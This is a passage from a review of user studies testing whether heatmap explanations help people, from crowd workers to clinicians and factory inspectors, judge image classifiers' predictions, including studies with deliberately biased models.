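People can also judge a label from what they already know about the thing it names. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) hid the class names in *HIVE* to prevent this. They ran 19 studies with 50 Mechanical Turk workers each, on ImageNet photographs and on birds of 200 species. Two of the four methods they tested, Grad-CAM and BagNet, produce heatmaps. BagNet is a network that scores small patches of the picture for each class and adds up the scores. Its heatmap displays those patch scores, so the heatmap is faithful by design. The other two methods match parts of the picture to patches from training photographs.

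In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that it was right.

| | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| Birds, BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet, BagNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

Participants believed most wrong predictions, which Kim and colleagues interpret as confirmation bias, meaning that people given an explanation tend to believe the prediction. But no group judged predictions without explanations, so we can't tell whether the explanations were the cause. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, the AI-only group saw no heatmaps but still accepted 58% of wrong dog labels on ordinary photographs.

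The distinction task was harder to pass by simply agreeing. Participants saw four heatmaps of the same photograph, each computed for a different unnamed class, and chose the one for the correct class. With Grad-CAM heatmaps of birds, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the network's prediction was right and 26.4% when it was wrong, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Participants also guessed which of the four classes the network had predicted. When the network was wrong, they identified its choice 53.6% of the time, about twice as often as they identified the correct species. The information in the heatmaps was therefore mostly about which class the network favoured, so someone who picks the most convincing heatmap will tend to repeat the network's mistake.

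With BagNet, participants only had to find the most strongly coloured heatmap to know what the network had predicted. They identified the prediction 50.4% of the time when the network was right and 30.0% of the time when it was wrong, which suggests that the heatmaps for the leading classes look similar even though they are faithful.

Beating random guessing is a weak test of usefulness. Kim and colleagues compared participants with chance because people who see neither names nor explanations can only guess, so a control group would have added no information. But someone using a classifier in practice also sees its prediction. When the network was right, accepting its prediction would have scored 100%, while participants scored 71.2%. People most need help when the prediction is wrong, and in those cases participants using Grad-CAM did no better than chance on birds.

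Participants still valued explanations. On average, they said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, or 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses.

### Guessing ages from faces

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, tested what happens when the heatmap is plainly wrong. They asked 1,058 Mechanical Turk workers to guess people's ages from photographs, with a bonus for the best performers. Each arm had about 83 people, who made ten guesses each. One arm worked alone, an AI-only arm saw a neural network's estimate, and three others saw the same network's estimate with a heatmap:

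- The sound maps applied integrated gradients to the network itself. They mostly highlighted the area around the eyes and lines on the face.
- The spurious maps came from a second network, which the researchers had trained on photographs whose background brightness varied with the person's age. These often highlighted the background as well as the face.
- The random maps placed blotches near the edge of the photograph without using any network.

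| | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 10.0 |
| Network alone | 8.5 |
| Person with the network's estimate (AI-only arm) | 8.4 |
| Estimate and sound map | 8.0 |
| Estimate and spurious map | 8.5 |
| Estimate and random map | 8.7 |

The estimate clearly helped, but none of the maps made a statistically significant difference beyond it. The averages follow the order expected from the maps' quality, so a small effect is possible. The researchers designed the experiment to detect differences of about one year.

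Faulty maps did not significantly reduce trust either. Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close a person's guess was to the network's estimate. After adjusting for differences between people and photographs, guesses were about half a year further from the estimate with either kind of faulty map than in the AI-only arm. The data are compatible with anything from a slight increase in trust to guesses 1.5 years further from the estimate for the random maps. Participants also rated how clear and reasonable the explanations were on a scale of 1 to 7, with averages of 5.4 for the sound maps, 5.1 for the spurious ones and 4.7 for the random ones.

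Some people did notice the problem. One wrote that the highlights were "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Another thought the AI was bad at recognising faces but went along with it because the ages seemed mostly right. This was sensible, because all the estimates came from the network that worked properly, and the faulty maps did not describe how it made them. The experiment shows that people often disregard a bad map when the predictions look good, but not whether they would keep trusting a network that really based its age estimates on the wall.

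When people did not see the model's age estimate, written advice helped them more than heatmaps did. A short guide telling them to look mainly around the eyes and at lines on the face reduced their error by 1.2 years. Sound heatmaps alone reduced it by about half a year, which was not statistically significant.

### Why right and wrong labels get similar maps

In Nguyen and colleagues' examples, the heatmaps often cover the main object whether the label is right or wrong, because the software computes the map for the label the network chose, and even a wrong label has some evidence behind it. If the network calls a Gordon setter a mountain dog, the evidence for "mountain dog" comes from the coat, head and build, as would the evidence for "Gordon setter". Grad-CAM blurs these areas into one patch over the dog and leaves out any markings that count against the label.

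Training photographs can show why a label is wrong. In one case, the network labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, but the nearest lorikeets in the training data all had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. A heatmap over the bird could not have shown this difference. With dogs, however, the nearest examples often looked almost identical to the true breed, and people accepted the wrong label.

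The similarity of the maps accounts well for heatmaps' failure to help people catch wrong ImageNet labels and for the difficulty of reading BagNet's maps. It does not explain why extremal perturbation made people accept more wrong dog labels, because a map that adds no information should leave decisions unchanged. The extra detail may have made the labels look better supported. Grad-CAM's maps of birds can't have been identical, since people often recognised the network's choice. Similarity also doesn't explain the age experiment, where the random maps had little effect even though they looked obviously different from the sound ones.

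Fok and Weld, whose 2023 review Müller cites, suggest that explanations help only when they let people verify the prediction. This broader account fits all three experiments better. A highlighted dog or face gives people nothing new to check, but a comparison with other possible labels might. *PCNN* (2023) offers some support for this. People who saw training examples only from the predicted class accepted up to 85% of labels, while those who saw examples from several likely classes accepted 65%.

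### Newer experiments

No direct replication of these experiments seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *DisParQ* (2026) borrows HIVE's multiple-choice format, but tests whether 120 people can match a visual concept to the right part of a picture rather than whether they can judge a label. *Explaining Facial Expression Recognition* (2025) compared LIME, SHAP and saliency maps with a control group by having people predict which emotion a model would assign to a face. Visual explanations based on facial action units, a standard set of muscle movements such as raising the brow, led to more appropriate trust than any of these methods or no explanation. This is consistent with the idea that people need to know what the model detected as well as where.

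The closest recent test of heatmaps in decisions, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, used abstract visual puzzles. In one experiment, 100 people in five groups chose the missing panel of a pattern, and four of the groups had help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. People solved 24.6% of the puzzles without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% in the groups with it. Adding an occlusion heatmap made no significant difference compared with the AI's answer alone, although a modest effect could easily go undetected with 20 people per group. In the paper's staged experiment, with 27 people, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after they saw a heatmap or written explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation.

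## Hospital clinicians shown a biased chest X-ray model

Clinicians' medical knowledge should help them recognise when a model relies on the wrong evidence. For example, they know that low bone density is not a sign of pneumonia, so they have reason to doubt a pneumonia diagnosis if the model's heatmap highlights thin bones. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has called for medical AI to be transparent enough for clinicians to review its reasoning.

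Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a model's biased predictions. They ran a randomised experiment from April 2022 to January 2023 and published the results in *JAMA* in December 2023. Biased predictions made clinicians much less accurate, and heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm.

### Three planted biases

The 457 participants were hospitalist physicians (doctors who specialise in caring for inpatients), nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. Each completed a web survey with nine vignettes, or short case descriptions, that gave a patient's symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. All the patients had acute respiratory failure, meaning their lungs had suddenly become unable to take in enough oxygen or remove enough carbon dioxide.

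For each patient, clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term narrowing of the airways) were each a cause. They also chose a treatment, which could include antibiotics, steroids and drugs that remove excess fluid.

The Hospitalist reports that the first two vignettes had no AI predictions and measured how accurate clinicians were on their own. The next six had AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. The last vignette included advice from a hypothetical colleague.

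The models scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the scores (the AI-only arm) and 226 to see a Grad-CAM heatmap on the X-ray as well, whenever a score was above 50. Nobody knew which kind of model had produced the scores. The trial record in trials.co's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis* describes three biases:

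| Biased diagnosis | When the model always gave a high score |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia | The patient was 80 or older |
| Heart failure | The patient's body mass index was 30 or more |
| COPD | The X-ray had a particular image filter on it |

Each clinician saw only one of these biases, and the scores for the other two diagnoses came from the standard model. The filter was unrelated to the patient. Age and weight can affect a patient's risk, but the pneumonia model gave every 85-year-old a high score whatever the X-ray looked like.

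Jabbour and colleagues intended the heatmaps to make the models' bias obvious. A biased model's heatmaps highlighted parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as areas of low bone density in patients over 80. The design also gave the heatmaps a good chance to help, because the errors planted in the biased models were scores that were too high, and high scores came with a heatmap.

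### Accuracy with and without heatmaps

Clinicians got 73% of the diagnoses right on the first two vignettes. The table shows the change in accuracy from that baseline in percentage points, with the resulting accuracy in brackets.

| | Scores only (AI-only arm) | Scores and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (about 76%) | +4.4 (about 77%) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (about 62%) | −9.1 (about 64%) |

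With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not (the table's figures differ by 2.2 because of rounding). The difference was not statistically significant, as Healthcare Dive also notes. With the standard model, the difference was 1.5 points. A rough calculation from the group sizes suggests that chance could shift these differences by two points or more in either direction.

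The experiment therefore can't rule out that heatmaps help by a few points. But even with heatmaps, clinicians who saw biased scores did much worse than they had without any AI. Heatmaps also don't explain most of the 4.4-point gain with the standard model, since about two thirds of it also appeared in the AI-only arm.

The baseline vignettes always came first, so practice or tiredness may have affected accuracy on the later ones. Neither would easily explain why accuracy rose with one model and fell with the other in the same six vignettes. The comparison between the two groups is even more reliable, because both saw the conditions in the same order.

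Most of the harm came from a fall in specificity, the share of people without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. Clinicians over-relied on the biased model by accepting its false alarms, and heatmaps did little to prevent this. Like the people who guessed ages in Chu and colleagues' experiment, the clinicians seem to have disregarded the warning in the heatmaps, but here the model's predictions were wrong.

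### Why the heatmaps did not expose the bias

One likely reason is that the clinicians were unfamiliar with the displays. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A clinician who knows how Grad-CAM works can infer from a highlight on the bones that the model's score depends on the wrong thing. One who doesn't may take the highlight for a rough pointer to the disease, or ignore it. Even people who notice an odd heatmap may not act on it. In another experiment, many of the lay testers who saw that a dog classifier's maps highlighted the background did not act on what they saw.

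Jabbour and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were clinicians who decide on treatment, and that others might understand the heatmaps better. Radiologists may be one such group, since heatmaps made them 4.7 percentage points better at finding lung lesions in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). However, that experiment did not use a deliberately biased AI, so the radiologists' training may not explain the difference in results.

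The highlighted areas may also have looked medically relevant. The ribs overlap the lungs in a chest X-ray, so a blurry Grad-CAM patch over a rib also covers lung tissue, and a clinician looking for pneumonia could easily read it as a sign of infection there. Jabbour describes the highlighted areas as completely unrelated to the disease, but that may have been clearer to people who knew about the planted bias. The filter would have been especially hard to show on a heatmap because it can change the whole picture.

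A third possibility is that clinicians lacked time. Reading a score is quicker than working out whether the heatmap supports it, so a hurried clinician might use only the score. The experiment did not vary how much time people had, so it can't show whether more time would have helped, though it would do little for someone who misunderstands the heatmap.

Clinicians also had little opportunity to learn from the biased model's record that its scores for one diagnosis were unreliable. They saw only three vignettes with biased predictions, nobody told them that the model had changed, and two of the three scores in each of those vignettes were still standard.

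### Vignettes and real patients

People answering a web survey can't examine the patient or order another test, and they know a mistake will not hurt anyone, so they may think less carefully than they would on a ward. Jabbour and colleagues list the web survey as a limitation, and their participants were also younger than average. In practice, clinicians who use a model for months might notice that it diagnoses pneumonia in nearly every very old patient, but they might also be busier and rely on it more.

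The artificial setting is a bigger problem for estimating the size of the errors than for comparing the groups. Both groups took the same survey, so the setting alone cannot explain why they performed so similarly. An experiment on real patients would also be hard to justify, because their clinicians would be using a model that the researchers had deliberately made worse.

In *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure*, Gupta, Pearce and colleagues (2025) reviewed AI tools for the same condition, excluding studies in simulated settings. They describe the tools' clinical impact as still unclear. Their review covers AI support in general, so even a clear benefit would not show whether heatmaps add any benefit.

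### Arrows on correct diagnoses

Other experiments have replaced the model's heatmap with marks drawn by an expert. This avoids blurry or misplaced highlights, but the marks are not feature attributions and provide no information about how a model works.

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) asked 223 physicians in the United States and Canada to diagnose patients from chest X-rays. Of the physicians, 106 were radiologists and 117 worked in internal or emergency medicine. Every case came with written findings and a suggested diagnosis. Half also had arrows on the X-ray pointing to the area the diagnosis was based on. A senior radiologist prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI and others that it came from a radiologist.

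Arrows increased accuracy by a statistically significant 5.7 percentage points among the internal and emergency physicians (p = 0.042). Radiologists improved by 3.4 points, but this gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.120). They already did very well without arrows, so they had less room to improve. The analysis used only six of the eight cases, because one patient had nothing abnormal to point to and a technical fault removed the arrows from another.

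All the advice in this experiment was correct, and Gaube and colleagues counted a diagnosis as accurate when the physician agreed with the advice. Higher accuracy therefore means only that physicians agreed more often. The arrows may have helped them see the abnormality for themselves, or may have made the advice more persuasive. If the arrows worked by persuasion, they would do harm when the advice is wrong. Gaube and colleagues thought their participants would also have followed wrong advice, because physicians had often done so in an earlier experiment with the same cases.

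### Boxes compared with example X-rays

Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues included wrong advice in an experiment that they ran from April to September 2022 and published in the journal *Radiology* in November 2024. As an explanation, one group saw a box around the part of the X-ray that supposedly led to the diagnosis, while the other saw the patient's X-ray beside a typical example of the diagnosed disease.

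The participants were 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, most of them still in training. Each read eight X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which the researchers described as comparable to experts in the field. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Participants looked at each X-ray before seeing the advice, which they could then accept, change or reject. Expert radiologists had prepared both kinds of explanation, so again no model had produced the boxes.

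*Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (Radiological Society of North America, 2024) reports the accuracy figures below. The times are the average number of seconds physicians spent on the AI's advice.

| | Box on the X-ray | Example X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time when the advice was right | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
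| Time when the advice was wrong | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Physicians were significantly more accurate with boxes than with examples when the advice was right. When it was wrong, they did badly with both, and the small difference was not significant. The experiment had far fewer cases with wrong advice, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

Physicians shown boxes also decided faster. They spent almost as little time on wrong advice as on right advice, which suggests that wrong advice seldom made them stop to check. Prinster and colleagues combined speed and agreement into a measure they call "simple trust", which is high when a physician quickly adopts the AI's diagnosis. Simple trust was higher with boxes than with examples, whether the advice was right or wrong. Yet the type of explanation had no significant effect on how useful physicians found the advice or how confident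 they felt, so they may not have realised it was influencing them.

Taken at face value, the accuracy figures imply that boxes would lead to more correct diagnoses than examples as long as the AI is right more than a quarter of the time, and a hospital is unlikely to use an AI less accurate than that. But if the physician is there to catch the AI's mistakes, neither explanation is adequate, because physicians made the wrong diagnosis in about three quarters of the cases where the AI's advice was wrong.

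The advantage of boxes also depended on the AI's stated confidence. When the advice was right, radiologists did better with boxes than with examples only if the AI reported low confidence, and the other physicians only if it reported high confidence. Prinster and colleagues suggest that radiologists were especially sceptical of examples given with low-confidence advice, and that the other physicians were easily swayed by high-confidence advice with a precise box.

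Everyone saw one of the two explanations, so the experiment can't show whether boxes are better or worse than advice alone, or how many of the mistakes physicians would have made without the AI. Jabbour and colleagues' study is more informative about whether highlighting helps people resist bad advice because it had an AI-only arm, although it tested only one kind of heatmap and three planted biases.

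In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) later reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images, and found a somewhat different pattern for examples. In several of the studies, explanations based on examples or medical concepts were associated with better results, including on objective measures. Feature attributions more often improved clinicians' opinions of the AI, but their effect on clinicians' decisions was less clear. Ud Din and colleagues consider the evidence methodologically fragile, so it does not establish that examples are generally better.

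## Specialists reading retinal photographs, brain scans and skin lesions

In most experiments, eye doctors, neurosurgeons and dermatologists judging images from their own field gained from the model's prediction, but adding a saliency map brought little or no measurable further benefit. These specialists, working with ordinary models, should be better placed to use a map than the hospital clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, who were not imaging specialists and were misled by deliberately biased models. The main exception to this pattern is a 2025 melanoma study, but its display also named the features the AI had detected, and its design does not rule out a practice effect.

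### Diabetic retinopathy

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye. Doctors grade it on a five-step scale that starts at no disease. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Sayres et al., 2019), ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 retinal photographs. They worked either unaided, with a chart of the model's score for each grade (the AI-only arm), or with both the chart and an integrated-gradients heatmap.

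The table shows how well they detected moderate or worse disease. Sensitivity is the share of eyes with that level of disease that they identified, and specificity is the share of all other eyes, including mildly diseased ones, that they correctly judged to be below that level.

| | Unaided | Model's grades (AI-only arm) | Grades and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 79.4% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
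| Specificity | 96.6% | 96.1% | 95.5% |

Nearly all of the gain in sensitivity came from the grades. The heatmap's extra 1.2 points are well within the uncertainty of the estimates.

Sayres and colleagues measured how often doctors chose exactly the right grade. With predicted grades and heatmaps, doctors were more accurate than unaided doctors on eyes with retinopathy (P < 0.001) but less accurate on eyes without it (P = 0.006), because they diagnosed disease in healthy eyes. Most of these errors don't lower the specificity figures, because a doctor who grades a healthy eye as mildly diseased has still correctly ruled out moderate disease.

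One possible reason for the over-diagnosis is that a heatmap draws attention to spots even when nothing is wrong with them, and a doctor looking for small lesions may mistake a highlighted spot for one. This matters most in screening, where healthy eyes usually outnumber diseased ones.

### Brain tumours

Jin and colleagues (2024) tested the same three conditions on glioma, a brain tumour that doctors grade by how aggressive it is. According to Ud Din and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 MRI scans, first alone, then with the AI's prediction, and finally with a SmoothGrad map as well. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the map. The prediction accounted for 5.2 of the 6.0 points gained, and the further gain with the map was not statistically significant.

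The neurosurgeons sometimes changed their diagnoses after seeing the map, but 31% of the changes that explanations prompted were incorrect. If the other 69% were corrections, the net accuracy gain of 0.8 points means that the map changed only about 2% of diagnoses.

### Named features for melanoma

Two studies of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, used a richer display than a heatmap. The earlier one, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), introduced an AI that tells melanomas from moles in magnified photographs. Fourteen dermatologists had labelled its training pictures with features they use in diagnosis, such as grey patterns or thick branched lines, and outlined where each one appeared. The AI predicts these features and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two that are typical of the disease.

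The explanation listed the detected features in words, rated the evidence for each as "strong" or "some", and outlined the areas of the photograph with the highest Grad-CAM scores. The team chose outlines because dermatologists complained that coloured heatmaps hid the lesion. Naming the features also addresses a problem Colin and colleagues found with the fox maps, which showed people where to look but not what in that area mattered.

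The text is faithful in one important respect, because the diagnosis follows from the listed features. It is less clear whether the outlines are faithful, because training penalized the AI when its Grad-CAM maps differed from the dermatologists' outlines, so the maps were partly designed to look plausible.

The study ran from July to December 2022, and 116 clinicians completed it, nearly all of them dermatologists. Each diagnosed 14 different lesions, half of them melanomas, plus one repeat. They worked without AI in the first phase, saw the AI's diagnosis in the second, and saw both the diagnosis and the explanation in the third. The figures below are for balanced accuracy, which is the average of accuracy on melanomas and on moles.

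| | No AI | AI-only phase | AI with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's diagnosis helped clinicians (P < 0.0001), but adding an explanation brought no significant further gain (P = 0.34). With the explanation, 52 clinicians improved, 34 got worse and 30 stayed the same. They agreed with the AI significantly more often overall. They also agreed more often with its mistakes, though this increase was not significant (P = 0.126), and there was no sign that explanations helped them catch errors. The AI had a balanced accuracy of 81%, so clinicians would have done better by accepting every diagnosis.

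Trust and confidence both rose significantly. Chanda and colleagues report average increases of 17.5% in trust and 12.3% in confidence. These figures look large because they appear to be averages of the relative change in each rating. On the ten-point scales, average trust rose from about 6.7 to just under 7.0, and average confidence from about 7.5 to 7.8. Clinicians did not trust the AI less when the display showed only weak evidence for its diagnosis.

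When a clinician and the AI both diagnosed melanoma, the clinician trusted the AI slightly more if it listed features the clinician had picked in the first phase (a correlation of 0.23). There was no such pattern for moles. The AI's most common explanation for a mole was "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that resembles a melanoma, because one dermatologist had used that label for most of the moles in the training data. Many participants disagreed with the label, which gives a doctor very little to check.

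### The 2025 result and the order of the phases

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested an improved version of the system between December 2023 and June 2024. Webcams or dedicated devices tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists as they diagnosed eight melanomas and eight moles. The dermatologists saw the AI's diagnosis in both phases of the study, but its explanation only in the second.

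With the explanation, the dermatologists' balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (P = 0.013). Of the dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. On average, each correctly classified less than half a lesion more out of 16. In the group tested on site with dedicated eye trackers, the gain was 2.3 points and not statistically significant, but that group had only 25 people.

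The team offers several reasons why this study found a benefit and the 2024 one did not. The new AI was more accurate, the display showed only its most confident explanation, and participants no longer had to rate their trust and confidence for every lesion. Any of these could matter, but the gains were 2.8 and 0.9 points, and with groups of this size chance could easily produce that difference.

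A practice effect is also possible, because all the dermatologists saw the explanations in the second phase, at least two weeks after diagnosing the same lesions in the same order. Chanda and colleagues concede that the first reading may have influenced the second, but cite research showing that doctors have limited memory for medical images they have seen before. This makes it less likely that the dermatologists recognised particular lesions, but they may still have become more used to the task or learned how far to trust the AI.

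The 2024 study doesn't settle this, although its last two phases made the same comparison in the same order. Practice and explanations together added only 0.9 points in the last phase, which suggests that practice has a small effect. But participants were then seeing the lesions for the third time, and people may learn most from the first repetition. That repetition came when the AI's diagnosis was introduced, so practice could also account for part of that 6-point gain. The fixed order makes the lack of a significant benefit from explanations in 2024 more convincing, because any practice effect would have worked in their favour.

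Showing half the dermatologists the explanations first would have solved the problem, as would including a control group that saw the AI's diagnosis alone both times.

Some of the 2025 gain may also have come from dermatologists following the AI more often. Among the 753 diagnoses in the eye-tracking analysis, they agreed with the AI on 644 in the first phase and 658 in the second. The AI's balanced accuracy was 86.5% on the test pictures from which the study drew its lesions, so closer agreement alone would tend to raise the dermatologists' score. The published accuracy figures aren't split by whether the AI was right, so it's unclear from them how much of the gain came from better judgement.

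Even if the explanation produced the whole gain, this would not show that heatmaps help, because neither study tested the named features and the outlines separately. The names may have produced most of the gain, since a dermatologist can check whether a lesion really has grey patterns. Pointing to the right place can be enough when the main difficulty is finding something, as with the lung lesions in Senoner and colleagues' experiment, but doctors already know where to look when a photograph has a single skin lesion in the middle.

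### Geneticists and facial photographs

In the preprint *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of a fixed order by randomly assigning medical geneticists to see AI predictions alone (18 people) or predictions with explanations (13 people). For each of 18 photographs of children's faces, they decided whether the child had one of five genetic syndromes or none. The explanations were a saliency map and a score for how much the eyes, nose and mouth each contributed. Everyone answered first without help, then again with the AI's output.

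The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was wrong on six of the 18. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy after people saw the AI's output.

| | Predictions only (AI-only arm) | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | +19.0 | +14.6 |
| AI wrong | −21.3 | −20.5 |
| All photographs | +5.6 | +3.1 |

The explanations made no significant difference, and wrong predictions did about the same harm in both groups. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

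When the AI was wrong, confidence fell by 0.15 points on a five-point scale in the group with explanations and by 0.06 in the AI-only group. When the AI was right, confidence rose by 0.41 and 0.30 points, respectively. The explanations may have made people slightly more doubtful about bad predictions, but that doubt did not lead to better diagnoses. Sümer and colleagues do not report a significance test for these differences, which may be due to chance.

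### Heatmaps before the AI's diagnosis

In all the experiments so far, people saw the prediction before the map or together with it. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) showed the map first. The participants were 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers. Radiographers take X-rays and, in some hospitals, also report on them. They looked for fractures and other abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand, first without AI help, then with a Grad-CAM heatmap, and finally with the AI's diagnosis and its stated confidence. The researchers collected the data between March and November 2021.

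The AI had done well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study. Each participant saw three of the 21.

| | Before any AI | After the heatmap | After the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, everyone | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong, everyone | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Abnormality present, students | 63.3% | 50.7% | 59.9% |
| Abnormality present, qualified | 68.4% | 64.5% | 84.8% |

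The heatmap did not help even when the AI was right. On examinations with an abnormality, it significantly lowered accuracy, from 65.9% to 57.6% with students and qualified radiographers weighted equally (p = 0.015), and students' accuracy fell the most. Students also reported changing their minds after 23.5% of heatmaps, compared with 14.3% for qualified radiographers. If the AI missed a fracture, its heatmap may have drawn attention to another part of the bone, and students may have become less sure of what they had seen themselves.

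The fall after the heatmap comes from a fair comparison, because participants judged the same X-rays immediately before and after seeing it. The gain after the AI's diagnosis is harder to interpret. Participants gave their earlier answers one picture at a time, but by the last stage they had seen every view of the injury, which could improve accuracy without any AI. No group saw the diagnosis without the heatmap, so the study also can't show whether people would have done better that way.

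Over 40% of these participants used a mobile phone, and accuracy was low throughout. The study shows that heatmaps from a weak model can mislead inexperienced readers, but it is weaker evidence about heatmaps from a good model viewed on a hospital screen.

### Finer maps and familiar colours

A map might also fail to help because it is badly designed. *Evidence-based XAI* (Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues, 2024) compared map designs for detecting spinal fractures, using 18 X-rays that two specialists had selected. The maps were class activation maps, the family that includes Grad-CAM. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the study had 16 participants.

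One comparison varied the network layer used to produce the map. Developers usually choose a late layer, as with Grad-CAM. Maps of lower-level features, which picked out smaller anatomical landmarks, were associated with higher accuracy, especially among experienced physicians.

The other comparison was between the usual two-colour scheme, which does not show whether the AI predicted a fracture, and a scheme that does. A physician in an earlier study had suggested the change. Accuracy was higher with the usual colours in every group, possibly because they were more familiar.

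Famiglini and colleagues conclude that developers should test such choices instead of relying on convention or expert opinion. Their results rank the maps against each other, so they do not show that the best map improves on the AI's prediction alone. The ranking also needs replication because the study used only 16 readers and 18 pictures.

### Favourable ratings and measured benefit

Clinicians often like explanations that do not measurably help them. In a 2026 review, Ud Din and colleagues counted how many of the studies that explicitly measured an outcome reported a positive effect on it. The counts cover all types of explanation, but 37 of the 51 studies used feature attributions.

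| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 (91%) |
| Understanding | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 (68%) |
| Resistance to wrong AI advice | 6 | 2 (33%) |

Most of the evidence on the first three outcomes comes from clinicians' own ratings. The figure for diagnostic decisions is almost as good, but it overstates what explanations contribute because the review includes comparisons with unaided reading as well as with AI alone. For example, it counts the glioma study as positive, although most of the gain in that study came from the AI's prediction. The studies had a median of only ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated most of them at high risk of bias.

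Several of the studies that compared explanations with AI alone had worse results than the table suggests. Twenty-eight clinicians diagnosing breast cancer were less accurate with more detailed explanations than with the simplest AI-only display. Sixteen orthopaedists did no better with saliency maps and AI predictions than with the predictions alone.

Clinicians' ratings can be wrong even about their own understanding. In one study, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood six kinds of AI output. But ratings sometimes agree with performance. Ten radiologists who looked for prostate lesions on MRI scans found the attribution maps hard to interpret and badly placed, and a companion study found no improvement in detection.

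The few studies that tested resistance to wrong advice give the most reason for caution. In one, ten clinicians who saw SHAP among other explanations followed 86% of the AI's predictions on cases that the researchers had chosen because the AI was wrong. In a larger experiment, with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical details reduced over-reliance. Ud Din and colleagues left this experiment out of their main count because people had drawn the explanations by hand.

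Only four of the 51 studies took place in real or nearly real clinical work, and their results conflict. One found a significant improvement in diagnosis across three centres. In another, 45 emergency physicians read chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19 with the help of an accurate AI, but neither its predictions nor its Grad-CAM heatmaps changed their diagnoses. The study therefore can't show whether heatmaps would matter to doctors who were willing to use the AI.

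## Factory inspectors and radiologists shown where to look

Heatmaps barely helped most of the specialists who judged retinal photographs, brain scans and skin lesions, but they clearly helped participants in two experiments that Senoner and colleagues published in December 2024. Factory workers looked for defects on circuit boards in one, and radiologists looked for lung lesions in the other. The team preregistered both experiments, filing its hypotheses and its rules for excluding participants in advance.

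In each experiment, the AI-only arm saw an AI score from 0 to 100 for every picture, and the other arm saw the same score with a heatmap. A score below 90 indicated a possible defect or lesion. Participants knew the AI could make mistakes, but not how often it did.

### Defects on circuit boards

The first experiment took place at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, in June and July 2021. The 48 workers in the final sample averaged 13.8 years of experience. They judged photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect such as a missing or wrong component. They had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per board, and could compare each board with a photograph of a faultless one.

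Balanced accuracy averaged 88.6% in the AI-only arm and 96.3% with heatmaps. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 3.3 to 12.0 percentage points. The average worker in the AI-only arm missed about five of the 28 defective boards and rejected about eight of the 172 good ones. With heatmaps, the average worker missed about two and rejected about one. Workers with heatmaps took no longer to decide.

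The AI's balanced accuracy was 95.6%, so workers in the AI-only arm would have done better on average by always following its score. With heatmaps, 73.1% of workers outperformed the AI.

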